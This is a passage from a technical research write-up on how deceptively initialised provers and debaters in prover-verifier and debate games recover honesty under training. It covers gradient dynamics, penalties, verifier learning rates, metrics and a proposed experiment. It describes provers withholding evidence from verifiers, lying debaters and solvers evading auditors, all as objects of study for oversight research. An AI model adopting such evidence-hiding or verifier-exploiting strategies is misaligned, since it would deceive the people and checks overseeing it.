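In the standard game, the overlap fell from 42.7 to 10.8 when the code became about five points more accurate. Liu and colleagues reduced the damage by making the generator and predictor share part of their network. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) changed the objective so that the predictor also learned from the whole review and the generator had to choose words that led to the same prediction as the full text. Under this objective, the code had little effect at any strength tested.

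These generators were not hiding evidence from an opponent. The standard game also gave them little incentive to change, since the predictor was right 87.6% of the time with the strongest code and 90.0% without one. An experiment on deception needs a larger payoff gap, or the prover may keep its starting behavior because that already gets a high payoff.

### Which players start corrupted

The simplest design is to corrupt only the prover and pair it with a verifier that already checks properly. Corrupting the verifier as well can remove the incentive to recover. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) explains this with a review that has one informative sentence and one less informative one. Each player earns −1 if both use the better sentence and −2 if both use the worse one. From there, both earn −10 if only the generator switches to the better sentence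 and −20 if only the predictor does.

With these payoffs, the predictor gains from switching only if the generator picks the better sentence more than two thirds of the time. A generator choosing at random picks it half the time, so a corrupted predictor can keep the pair on the worse sentence even if the generator starts with no preference for it.

*Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) corrupts only the predictor. It first trains the predictor alone on the first sentence of each review, which is usually about appearance, then trains it with a new generator on the full reviews. When the task was to judge aroma, the overlap in the standard game was 61.5 after 10 rounds of this pretraining and 11.0 after 20. For palate, it was already 5.5 after 10 rounds.

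The erasure channel shows how a corrupted verifier affects a deceptive prover. Suppose the inputs are balanced and the prover sends "1" on only 1% of the inputs that are 1 and the blank on all other inputs. The verifier always accepts the blank but accepts "1" only half the time, because it has rarely received it. If the prover earns 1 for each acceptance, the honest move earns 0.5 on average and the blank earns 1, so training will make the prover even less honest. If the verifier also always accepted "1", the two moves would earn the same and training would not favor either.

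The verifier has to learn first. Input 1 produces 0.99/1.99, or 49.7%, of the blanks, so under the logarithmic loss the verifier's acceptance rate for blanks should fall to that figure. It can learn this quickly because almost every game contains a blank. But if it still accepts "1" only half the time, honesty has an advantage of just 0.003. The advantage grows to about 0.5 only once the verifier learns to accept every "1", which appears in just 0.5% of games. With a *p*<sub>0</sub> of 0.0001, a "1" appears in one of every 20,000 games.

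How strongly the verifier is corrected also depends on its learning rule. Under the logarithmic loss, wrongly accepting a blank with certainty produces a strong correction. A verifier that learns from the rewards for its own guesses may get no correction, because if it never rejects a blank, it never receives the reward for rejecting one. An experimenter can avoid this by starting the acceptance rate at 0.999 instead of 1.

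In debate, a deceptive start can easily affect both debaters. Both debaters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* started from the same model and trained against a frozen judge, so a deceptive starting model would have affected both. Suppose one debater answers, the other criticises, and the judge accepts any answer unless the critic exposes an error. If the critic exposes every error, a true answer earns 1 more unit of reward than a false one. If the critic starts out hiding errors and exposes only 1% of them, a true answer earns only 0.01 more on average.

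There is little evidence about which combination is hardest to recover from. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that very little earlier work analyses learning in debate. An experimenter should therefore corrupt one player first and add the others in separate runs.

### Controls

Training from a random start tests whether the players can learn the game at all with the chosen settings, and training from an honest start tests whether honesty lasts. If the honest prover drifts into withholding, a deceptive prover's failure to recover is only weak evidence that its starting habit caused the failure.

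The third control is a prover that is equally bad at the task but not deceptive. In the picture game, a deceptive prover can find the cross but sends a blank, whereas an unskilled prover cannot find the cross and points to cells at random. With 100 cells, the unskilled prover succeeds 1% of the time, the same as a deceptive prover with a *p*<sub>0</sub> of 0.01. The unskilled prover has to learn to find the cross, which the deceptive prover can already do. If the deceptive prover still improves more slowly, its habit of deceiving is probably holding it back.

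The starting policies should also have similar amounts of earlier training, because even training on the right skill can make a network harder to change. Anil and colleagues found that pretraining the prover in FindThePlus until it stopped improving hurt its later performance.

Bottman and Oblomkov used another control to separate honesty from skill. They replaced the checker with a "lottery" that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the rate the starting model would have received rewards. The lottery can reward a prover for trying to be honest, but it cannot teach the prover to write better proofs. Where honest verdicts stayed common, the share with a valid certificate rose from 77% to 86% or 87% under the checker but stayed at 77% under the lottery.

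### A specification to run

The following design for the picture game borrows many of its settings from the erasure-channel experiments of Anil and colleagues. The combination is untested.

1. **Game.** Use a 10 by 10 grid. In 40% of games, put a cross in a random cell, and otherwise leave the grid empty. The prover names a cell or sends a blank. The verifier sees a blank, an empty cell or a cross, then accepts or rejects. The prover earns 1 for each acceptance, and the verifier minimises its logarithmic loss.
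2. **Prover.** Use a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, leaky ReLU activations and layer normalisation. Give it a softmax output over the 101 possible messages.
3. **Honest start.** Train the prover on correct examples until it names the cross 99.9% of the time and sends a blank for the empty grid. Save a copy.
4. **Deceptive starts.** Make three versions from that copy. For the first, raise the output bias for the blank until the prover's honesty falls to *p*<sub>0</sub>. For the second, train every layer to imitate a liar that names the cross with probability *p*<sub>0</sub> and otherwise sends a blank. For the third, reward the prover against a verifier that accepts only blanks, and stop when its honesty reaches *p*<sub>0</sub>.
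5. **Strengths.** Use 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001 with each method. For exactly 0, set the bias for the blank to 200, which makes every other probability round to zero in single-precision arithmetic.
6. **Checks before the game.** Calculate the prover's honesty on all 100 pictures with a cross, and discard any start whose average is more than 10% from its target. Fit a linear classifier to the last hidden layer to see whether the network still registers where the cross is.
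7. **Controls.** Include the honest start, an untrained network, and an unskilled network that has learned to name a random cell on every picture. Give the unskilled network as many training steps as the imitation version with a *p*<sub>0</sub> of 0.01.
8. **Verifiers.** Run each start against a frozen verifier that accepts only a cross, a learning verifier that accepts each of its three observations half the time at first, and a learning verifier that starts by accepting 99.9% of blanks and half of everything else. Let the learning verifiers update five times for each prover update, with label smoothing of 0.05.
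9. **Training.** Use batches of 2,000 games and the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0003. Reset the optimiser before the game begins and use no penalty on large parameters. Make the prover's moves more likely when they earn more than the batch average, and do not pass gradients through the verifier.
10. **Length and repeats.** Run 40,000 prover updates with 20 random seeds per condition. Record the prover's honesty and the payoff gap every 100 updates.

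This makes 13 starts, three verifiers and 780 runs. The networks are small, and Anil and colleagues ran their erasure-channel experiments on a laptop. Their verifier learned the right protocol at around iteration 400, so 40,000 updates leave ample time for slower recovery. The prover with a *p*<sub>0</sub> of exactly 0 should not change. If it does, something other than the game's rewards is changing the policy, and the experimenter should find the cause before interpreting the other runs.

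## Training from the deceptive start

Anil and colleagues proved two theorems about where gradient descent ends up in the erasure channel, a game in which the prover may send either the true input or a blank. Training ends in the honest protocol when both players learn at the same time, but with the prover sending only blanks when the prover commits first. Both theorems use the same losses and permit the same starting policies.

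### Why the two theorems disagree

Let *a* be the probability that the prover sends "1" on input 1, and *b* the probability that it sends "0" on input 0. The proof for simultaneous play assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, so it always has its best response to the current *a* and *b*. A little smoothing, of strength λ, keeps its acceptance rates away from 0 and 1. It then accepts

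- "1" at the rate (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ),
- "0" at the rate λ/(1 + 2λ),
- blanks at the rate (1 − *a* + λ(2 − *a* − *b*)) / ((2 − *a* − *b*)(1 + 2λ)).

Suppose λ = 0.05 and the prover starts by sending "1" on only 1% of the inputs that are 1, and blanks the rest of the time. The verifier accepts 95% of "1" messages and 50% of blanks, so the prover's loss falls if it sends "1" more often. As it does so, a growing share of the blanks comes from input 0, and the verifier accepts fewer of them, only 13% once *a* reaches 0.9. Sending a blank on input 1 therefore adds more to the prover's loss as *a* rises, and *a* keeps rising until it reaches 1.

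The theorem requires every permitted message to have a positive probability at the start, because the verifier has to see a message to learn what it means. As long as *a* is above 0, the verifier's acceptance rate for "1" does not depend on *a*, so one certificate in a million games is enough if the verifier has unlimited time. If *a* is exactly 0, the acceptance rate stays where it started. Blanks on input 0 matter for a similar reason, because the verifier learns from them to doubt blanks.

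In the prover-first theorem, the prover's update also accounts for the verifier's reaction. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and the smoothing is negligible. With the verifier held fixed, raising *a* reduces the prover's total loss over the two inputs at a rate of 0.69. With the verifier's reaction included, raising *a* increases the loss at a rate of 0.31, because each extra certificate gives the verifier more reason to distrust the remaining blanks, which the prover needs on input 0. Honesty returns under simultaneous play because the prover's update ignores this effect. An experimenter could accidentally reintroduce it, for instance by differentiating through the verifier's learning steps or by selecting provers on the reward they earn after the verifier has retrained.

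Anil and colleagues also ran the simultaneous game with small neural networks and 16 possible messages, updating the verifier five times for each prover update. The verifier soon learned that "0" meant input 0, and it learned the full protocol at around iteration 400. The test was favourable partly because the prover started from ordinary random weights, so the certificate was probably about as common as the other messages. The prover also learned through a Gumbel-softmax estimator, which approximates gradients through a discrete message and gives some information about messages the prover did not send, whereas a prover that learns only from the rewards for its own messages gets less information.

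### How long a rare honest move takes to spread

The proof for simultaneous play applies to training that adjusts the probabilities directly. With a softmax policy, recovery from a small *p*<sub>0</sub> can take much longer. The simplest case has one honest move, one lie and a fixed verifier, and the honest move earns *D* more than the lie.

Let *p* be the current probability of the honest move and θ = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) its score relative to the lie. As before, the slope of the average reward with respect to θ is *Dp*(1 − *p*), and gradient ascent raises θ at that rate. Since *p* itself changes by *p*(1 − *p*) for each unit of θ,

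d*p*/d*t* = *Dp*²(1 − *p*)².

Here *t* is the number of updates times the learning rate. One factor of *p*(1 − *p*) appears because a rare move has little effect on the average reward, and the other because a change in score hardly moves a probability that is close to zero. Integrating from *p*<sub>0</sub> to one half gives the time until honesty is as likely as lying:

*T* = [1/*p*<sub>0</sub> − 1/(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) + 2 ln((1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/*p*<sub>0</sub>)] / *D*.

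For small *p*<sub>0</sub>, the term 1/*p*<sub>0</sub> dominates, so a start that is 100 times less honest takes about 100 times as long.

Natural gradient removes one of the two factors by dividing the slope by *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how strongly the policy's behaviour depends on its score. The score then rises at the constant rate *D*, and the time to even odds is only ln((1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/*p*<sub>0</sub>)/*D*. The table compares the two methods for *D* = 1. Its last two columns cover sampling and a penalty for leaving the starting policy, both explained below.

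| *p*<sub>0</sub> | Time, plain gradient | Time, natural gradient | Chance of no honest move in 1,000 plays | Penalty above which honesty stays a minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 2.2 | Almost 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 4.6 | 0.004% | 0.22 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 9.2 | 90% | 0.11 |

Under the plain gradient, a prover that starts with honesty at 0.0001 spends about 9,000 of its 10,017 time units with honesty below 0.001. An experimenter who stopped there would see almost no change, although nine tenths of the time needed had passed. In the picture game, only 40% of the pictures contain a cross, which reduces the average gap to 0.4 and increases the time needed to about 25,000 units.

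The same equation describes learning to lie. If a prover starts at even odds and lying earns *D* more than honesty, its probability of honesty falls to *p*<sub>0</sub> in the same time *T*. With exact gradients and a single score, unlearning a lie that came from reward training takes as long as learning it, provided the two payoff gaps are equal.

Under natural gradient, the policy in this example follows the replicator equation, a model from evolutionary game theory in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far it outperforms the average. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that the ordinary softmax update differs from this equation by an extra factor of the move's own probability. They remove that factor from neural-network training with a one-line change that leaves the softmax out of the gradient calculation.

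A general theorem gives a much looser bound on recovery time than the formula. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that with exact gradients the shortfall in reward after *t* updates is at most 1/(*c*²*t*), where *c* is the lowest probability that the best move ever has during training. With two moves and a *p*<sub>0</sub> of 0.0001, the theorem guarantees even odds of choosing the best move only after 200 million updates. The calculation above implies roughly 12,500 in their set-up, which gives each move its own score and uses a learning rate of 0.4. The theorem therefore confirms that recovery happens eventually, but its bound is too loose for setting the length of a run.

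### More than two moves

With two moves and a fixed payoff gap, the probability of the honest move can only rise, but with a third move it can fall first. Mei and colleagues tested a policy on three moves worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, starting with a probability of 0.94 on the worst one. When the best move started at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped those two probabilities, it needed more than 7,000 updates.

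The difference comes from the update rule, which changes each move's score at a rate equal to the move's probability times the gap between its reward and the current average. At the bad start, the average reward is 0.149, and the second-best move's score rises more than four times as fast as the best move's. The policy therefore learns the second-best move first and must then switch to the best one, which earns only 0.1 more. A deceptive prover could follow the same path from a crude lie to one that usually works. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls this sensitivity to the start a "gravity well".

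In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) trace the problem to moves that are worse than the current habit. These moves pull the average reward below what the habit earns, so the habit looks better than average and training reinforces it.

The picture game with a frozen, properly checking verifier is safe from this, because a blank and a wrong cell both earn nothing. The divisor task is not safe when the verifier skips the divisibility check in 30% of games, because a claim that fails both checks then earns 0, while the false claim of 106 earns 0.3. Suppose the prover starts with a probability of 0.0001 on the truth, 0.01 on worthless claims and the rest on 106. Near such a start, the truth becomes more likely relative to 106 only if it is at least 0.21 times as likely as the worthless claims, and here the ratio is 0.01. If each kind of claim has its own score,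 the probability of the truth falls to about one in 68,000 before it starts to rise. The rise from there takes more than six times as long as it would have from the original start without the worthless claims, a delay that an experimenter who records only *p*<sub>0</sub> would miss.

Mei and Osband's remedy weights each play by its "delight", the product of how much better than average it did and how surprising it was. In the limiting version, the update leaves out every play that did worse than average. The weighted method escapes the bad start in the three-move example much faster than the ordinary one.

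Mei and Osband describe the escape time as logarithmic in the ratio of the habit's initial probability to that of the best move. But their bound also divides by the probability that the starting policy does anything other than its habit. For a prover with two moves, that probability is *p*<sub>0</sub>, so the factor of 1/*p*<sub>0</sub> remains. This prover has no move worse than the lie for the method to ignore, and near the start the method's limiting version moves at almost the same speed as ordinary training. The method did recover faster than ordinary training when a small neural network had to label MNIST digits from bad starts. But Mei and Osband also give an exact counterexample in which sharing parameters across situations leaves the method stuck at a suboptimal mixture.

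Training can also favour one kind of honesty over another. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) model a policy as a mixture of fixed policies whose weights change during training. They prove that policies earning less than the highest reward die out, and that among those earning the highest reward, whichever started with more weight becomes increasingly dominant. Suppose a deceptive start gives 98.9% of the weight to a policy that lies, 1% to one that is honest only on the training questions and 0.1% to one that is honest everywhere. If lying earns 0 and both honest policies earn 1, the ratio of narrow to general honesty starts at 10 to 1 and reaches about 86 to 1 by the time lying has fallen to half of the mixture. Natural gradient would keep the ratio at 10 to 1. Real networks do not consist of fixed policies,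 but Barzdukas and colleagues also built a small language model to approximate such a mixture. Training it on one set of questions reduced its accuracy on a differently labelled copy of the same questions from 40% to zero.

In games with many turns, delays can compound. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a long chain of decisions with at most three options each. The number of updates each stage needs is at least about the 1.5th power of the number needed two stages earlier. Ignoring constants, if one stage takes 1,000 updates, the stage two places later takes about 32,000, and the stage two places after that takes about 5.6 million. This happens with exact gradients and a policy that starts by choosing evenly among its options. The chain is a worst case and does not resemble a debate, but it is a reason not to apply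 the formula for *T* to a game where an honest opening is rewarded only after several more good moves. With natural gradient, the number of updates grows only polynomially with the length of the task.

### Learning from sampled plays

The calculations so far have used the exact slope. In practice, training estimates the slope from the prover's own plays, and a batch with no honest move provides no learning signal. When *p*<sub>0</sub> is 0.0001, it takes about 30,000 plays to have a 95% chance of at least one honest move.

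The prover also has to play the honest move many times to recover. With a learning rate of 1 and a *D* of 1, one honest play in a batch of 1,000 raises the score by about 0.001. The score has to rise by 9.2 to reach even odds, which takes about 10,000 honest plays. The sampled updates match the exact gradient on average, so *T* is still a fair estimate, but almost all the early progress comes from a few batches.

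Natural gradient works very differently with samples, because it has to divide the update for each play by that play's probability. A single honest play in the same batch would raise the score by about 10, enough to pass even odds at once. Nearly all the delay then comes from waiting for that play, which takes ten batches on average. The drawback is that the updates are noisier. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) explains that the replicator-style update has higher variance because, unlike the ordinary softmax update, it does not cancel this division. If a verifier accepts a rare false claim by luck, dividing by the claim's small probability makes the claim much more likely to be repeated. The paper proposes a capped correction that lies between the two methods.

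The optimiser also affects the timing. Adam, which Anil and colleagues used, rescales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients, and this offsets some of the slowdown from a small *p*<sub>0</sub>. To compare a run with *T*, an experimenter should use plain gradient ascent on a single score, then repeat the run with the network and Adam.

### Penalties, bonuses and restarts

Many training methods subtract a penalty when a policy moves away from its starting point, usually to keep it from losing useful skills. If the start is deceptive, the penalty protects the deception. A common form is *b* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The prover then maximises

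*pD* − *b*[*p* ln(*p*/*p*<sub>0</sub>) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>))].

Setting the derivative to zero gives the odds of honesty at the optimum:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = [*p*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)] · e<sup>*D*/*b*</sup>.

For a *p*<sub>0</sub> of 0.01 and a *D* of 1, honesty reaches 99.6% with a penalty *b* of 0.1, 60% with a penalty of 0.2, and 22% with a penalty of 0.3. Honesty stays in the minority whenever *b* exceeds *D*/ln((1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/*p*<sub>0</sub>), which is about 0.22 here. These are the best policies under the penalised reward, so longer training would not improve them. Someone who saw honesty level off at 22% might wrongly blame the prover's habit or the rules of the game, when the cause was the penalty.

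An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for being unpredictable, has the opposite bias. Mei and colleagues proved that the bonus makes convergence exponentially fast, but towards a policy that still plays every move some of the time. With two moves and a bonus of strength τ, the odds of honesty at the optimum are e<sup>*D*/τ</sup>. This is the penalty formula with the deceptive starting policy replaced by one that plays both moves equally often. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes a related remedy, a logarithmic barrier that penalises probabilities close to zero.

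Either remedy could restore honesty in a prover that hardly ever makes the honest move. But an entropy bonus would raise honesty from 0.0001 to one half even if honesty and lying earned the same reward, so the rise would not count as recovery under the game's rewards. Experiments that use a bonus should include a run with no payoff gap to measure how much of the change the bonus causes. Mei and colleagues also suggest using the bonus first and then switching it off. The final policy would then depend on the game's rewards, although the exploration would still have come from the bonus.

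Some training schedules go further than a penalty and reset the prover to its starting policy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* trains the provers and then the verifier in each round, restarting each from its base model. If the prover's base model were deceptive, the prover would return to *p*<sub>0</sub> at the start of every round, so it would have to recover within a single round, however many rounds the experiment ran.

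### When the opponent learns too

When the opponent is also learning, the best move can keep changing. If the only equilibrium requires both players to randomize their moves, ordinary gradient updates may circle it without converging.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, describe a game of this kind. A solver behaves well or badly, and an auditor decides whether to check. Suppose the solver gains an extra 0.3 from behaving badly and loses 1 if it fails an audit, while the auditor loses 0.2 on each check and gains 1 when it catches bad behaviour. The solver does better by behaving well when the auditor checks more than 30% of the time, and the auditor does better by checking when the solver behaves well less than 80% of the time. At the only equilibrium, the solver behaves well 80% of the time and the auditor checks 30% of the time.

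Heavier penalties do not make this solver more honest at equilibrium. If the penalty for a failed audit is 2, the auditor needs to check only 15% of the time, and the solver still misbehaves in one case out of five. If the solver were fully honest, the auditor would have no reason to make checks that reduce its own payoff. The erasure channel has an honest equilibrium partly because checking a certificate there does not reduce the checker's payoff.

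Suppose both players adjust their probabilities by gradient ascent. When the auditor checks often, the solver becomes more honest. The auditor then checks less, and the solver starts to cheat again. With a learning rate of 0.1 and simultaneous updates, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.01, so players that start 0.1 away are 0.16 away after 100 updates. If the players take turns updating, each responding to the other's latest move, they stop spiraling outward but keep circling the equilibrium.

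An optimistic update corrects for the change in the other player's behaviour by counting the latest slope twice and subtracting the previous one. In the same example, it brings the players to within about 0.06 of equilibrium after 100 updates. But the solver still misbehaves 20% of the time at that equilibrium, so a better learning rule cannot produce full honesty if the game does not reward it. Agarwal and colleagues instead change the rewards during training to keep the players near good behaviour that is not an equilibrium.

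Averaging strategies over time is the other standard remedy. In many zero-sum games, the current strategies keep moving while their average approaches equilibrium, but this depends on the learning rule. Hennes and colleagues compared two rules on a biased version of rock-paper-scissors. The time average reached the equilibrium under replicator dynamics but not under softmax gradient.

Average results are also a poor guide to the current policy. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) studied online gradient descent in games with two moves per player. The learners' regret (how much more the best fixed move would have earned) grew more slowly than the number of rounds, even though their strategies moved away from equilibrium. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) found that randomly sampled play concentrates around deterministic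 strategies, even where the equilibrium is mixed. If this happened in a toy debate, one saved copy of a debater might look completely honest and a later copy completely dishonest.

An average can also hide a successful recovery. A prover that starts at 0.0001 and follows the plain gradient for 20,000 time units ends up almost always honest, but its average honesty over the run is only about half.

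Other results suit recovery better because they guarantee that the latest strategies converge. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) proves this for an update in which each player looks ahead to a near-best response. But the theorem assumes that the equilibrium is unique and that players start by choosing evenly among their moves. Neither condition holds here, since the erasure channel has more than one equilibrium and players with a deceptive start already favor some moves over others.

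Debate theory also gives no recovery time for a debater that starts out lying. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* describes earlier work that treats debate as a repeated game with fixed payoffs, where classic results show that time-averaged play converges. The earlier work assumes that the equilibrium answer is correct. The guarantee in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* assumes a training method that converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium.

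A policy that has settled on one move can also respond slowly when its opponent changes. Hennes and colleagues showed this with matching pennies, where one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails. The opponent chose heads for the first 40% of rounds, then tails. Softmax gradient adapted slowly because tails had become rare in its play, and its regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a third move that always lost, softmax gradient's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Hedge, an algorithm that adds each move's payoff directly to that move's score, kept nearly constant regret. A prover that learned to hide from a gullible verifier and then met a careful one would face the same kind of change.

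### How fast the verifier should learn

The verifier's learning speed matters most when it does not yet trust the certificate. If it accepts 30% of "1" messages and 50% of blanks, as in the earlier erasure-channel example, the prover keeps becoming less honest until the verifier learns to trust "1".

How much honesty is lost in the meantime depends on how often the prover and verifier update, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the prover has one score and receives a reward of 1 for each acceptance, while the verifier has a separate score for each message and minimises its logarithmic loss. Both use plain gradients with the same learning rate, and the verifier accepts blanks 50% of the time throughout. With five verifier updates for each prover update, honesty falls to about 97% of its starting value before the verifier accepts certificates more often than blanks. With 20 prover updates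 for each verifier update, it falls to about 6%.

These proportions are almost the same for any small *p*<sub>0</sub>. A rare certificate slows the verifier's learning about "1" and the prover's learning about honesty by the same factor. Recovery from a more deceptive start therefore takes longer, but the same player still learns first. The time to even odds grows roughly as 1/*p*<sub>0</sub>, so a sixteenfold fall in honesty makes the later recovery take about 16 times as long.

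A verifier that starts by accepting 99.9% of blanks does less damage than one might expect if it learns from the true answers, because it corrects this mistake within a few units of time. With the same five-to-one schedule, even a prover with a *p*<sub>0</sub> of 0.1 loses less than a tenth of its honesty before the verifier does so.

Anil and colleagues tried between 1 and 50 verifier updates per prover update and settled on five for the erasure channel, which made training more stable. Extra updates were especially helpful early on, when the verifier might otherwise learn to ignore the prover. Their proof assumes that the verifier adapts almost instantly. This assumption does not lead to the bad result of having the prover commit first, as long as the prover's update still treats the verifier as fixed.

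The toy experiments closest to a full recovery test are those that Mei and colleagues, and Mei and Osband, ran from bad starts, but they have no second player. For the picture game, it makes sense to begin with the frozen verifier, where the formula predicts the recovery time of a prover with a single score. If the prover recovers against the frozen verifier but fails from the same start when the verifier learns, the experimenter can look for the cause in how the two players learn together.

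## Measuring recovery and spotting false recovery

A rise in honesty does not by itself show that a prover has recovered. The verifier may be right without relying on the prover's evidence, and a prover that has stopped lying may start again after very little training. Conversely, a run that looks like a failure may be partway to recovery. Telling these cases apart takes several measurements.

### What to record

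An experimenter should record the following at regular intervals:

- Honest-move probability: how often the prover makes the honest move, calculated from its output probabilities on every input. The lowest value matters as well as the average, because a prover may still lie on rare inputs.
- Selection accuracy and judge accuracy, if the game is a debate. In the picture game the prover always argues for a cross, so only the verifier's accuracy applies.
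- Exploitability: how much each player could gain by switching to its best response.
- Payoff gap: the advantage of honesty over the best lie or omission, against the current verifier.
- Recovery time: the number of updates until honesty reaches a preset threshold.

The threshold for recovery might be 95% honesty, held for 1,000 updates. Without the 1,000-update requirement, a prover whose honesty rises and falls would count as recovered the first time it passed 95%. Anil and colleagues stopped their erasure-channel runs as soon as the frozen verifier made no errors in their tests. That was enough to show that the players could learn the protocol, but not whether they would keep following it with more training.

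Measuring recovery times also takes many seeds. Even if all 20 of 20 seeds recover, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Suppose instead that 12 of the 20 recover after an average of 8,000 updates, and the other eight have not recovered when the runs end at 40,000. That average leaves out the eight failures. The median over all 20 includes them, and computing it only requires counting each failure as longer than 40,000 updates.

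### Exploitability in the erasure channel

In the erasure channel, where the prover wants the verifier to guess 1, suppose the two inputs are equally common. The prover sends "1" on 10% of the inputs that are 1 and a blank otherwise. The verifier accepts 90% of "1" messages, 50% of blanks and 5% of "0" messages. Using base-2 logarithms, the prover's loss is 0.15 when it sends "1" and 1 when it sends a blank.

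On input 1, the prover's average loss is 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 1, or about 0.92. On input 0 its loss is 1, so its average over both inputs is about 0.96. Its best response is to send "1" on every input 1, which lowers the loss there to 0.15, and to keep sending the blank on input 0. That would lower the average to about 0.58, so the prover's exploitability is the difference, about 0.38.

The verifier's loss is also 0.96. Its best response is to accept every "1" and 47% of blanks, because 0.9 of every 1.9 blanks come from input 1. That lowers its loss only to 0.95, so its exploitability is about 0.01. The prover, however, has a strong incentive to become more honest.

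The table compares this state with two others.

| State | Honest-move probability | Prover's exploitability | Verifier's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Near pooling: verifier accepts 30% of "1" messages and 50% of blanks | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Honest, with a verifier trained with smoothing of 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.07 |

The deceptive pair in the second row looks closer to equilibrium than the honest pair in the third. Smoothing keeps the honest verifier's acceptance rates at about 95% and 5%, and the ordinary loss penalizes the gap from 100% and 0%. Using the smoothed loss from training removes this false alarm, but the experimenter still has to consider exploitability and honesty together.

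In larger games, an exact best response takes too long to compute. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) used search and reinforcement learning to train an approximate one. The resulting estimate converged to the exact value in small games, and in large games the trained opponents exploited even an AlphaZero agent, a strong player trained through self-play. But a trained opponent that finds no weakness may have missed the best response.

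### Why no single curve is enough

The 2026 image experiments show how a loss curve can mislead. In one design, the judge learned only to predict whether the answering debater's claim was correct. It output a single confidence score, which the answering debater tried to raise and the opponent tried to lower. The judge's loss fell steadily throughout training, but with ten of the thirteen judges, selection accuracy ended between 9.8% and 10.3%, which is chance for ten classes. The other three, all under the asymmetric rule, reached at most 20.4%.

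A judge can lower its loss in this design just by learning how often claims are true. If one claim in ten is true, a judge that gives every claim a 10% chance has an average loss of 0.47, compared with 1 for a judge that always says 50%. But this judge gives all ten classes the same score, so the debater has no reason to name the right one. This may have happened in the experiment. The experimenters advise training the judge to predict the answer itself.

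High judge accuracy can mislead too. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine a judge that believes whatever an AI agent tells it. When they let a language model choose which answer to defend on school maths problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be highly accurate while providing no oversight.

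The agent score difference is what an agent earns for arguing the true answer minus what it earns for arguing the false one. For example, if an honest argument leaves the judge 80% confident in the true answer and a dishonest one leaves it 60% confident in the false answer, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. It is zero for the credulous judge, who is equally confident in whichever answer the agent argues for. The paper that proposed this measure used a language model to imitate a liar, but in a toy game the experimenter can use the best lie, which makes the measure a version of the payoff gap.

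Selection accuracy can mislead as well, as it did under the symmetric scoring rule.

### When the verifier is right for the wrong reason

A verifier may learn to infer the input from a pattern in the prover's messages. In the 16-message erasure channel, suppose the prover never sends "1", but happens to send one particular blank whenever the input is 1 and a different blank whenever it is 0. A verifier that accepts only the blank sent on input 1 is always right, although the prover has given it no proof.

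Here the honest-move probability of zero would reveal the problem. In FindThePlus, the messages are lists of numbers with no agreed meaning, so the experimenter may not know which ones are honest, but can check by replacing the prover. In the erasure channel, a new prover that always sends the accepted blank cuts the verifier's accuracy from 100% to 50%. One way to search for such provers is to train the existing one further against a frozen verifier, as Anil and colleagues did.

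A verifier can also ignore the prover and guess well. In the picture game, a verifier that rejects everything is right 60% of the time, and it would be right 95% of the time if only 5% of the pictures contained a cross.

Research on how artificial agents learn to communicate offers a check for false recovery. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) distinguishes positive signaling, where messages reflect what the sender saw or intends to do, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. It defines listening by comparing how the receiver behaves when it gets the real message with how it behaves when it gets a message of zeros. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) adds that informative messages don't guarantee communication, since the receiver could be ignoring them.

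The check measures the verifier's accuracy again with the messages replaced by zeros. A network that never saw zeros in training may react strangely to them, so a second version that swaps messages between pictures is also worth running. If accuracy barely changes in either version, the verifier's success is not evidence about the prover. If the prover in such a game points to every cross, the verifier's rewards did not make it honest, and the experimenter should look for another cause, such as an entropy bonus.

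### When the prover is honest only for now

A debater may be honest only because its current opponent catches its lies. In a debate with several turns, each player sees the other's moves, so it could behave differently against a weaker opponent. The experimenter should therefore test the debater's honesty against a freshly trained opponent and one that rarely objects, before training the debater any further. If it starts choosing misleading evidence straight away, its honesty was specific to the old opponent.

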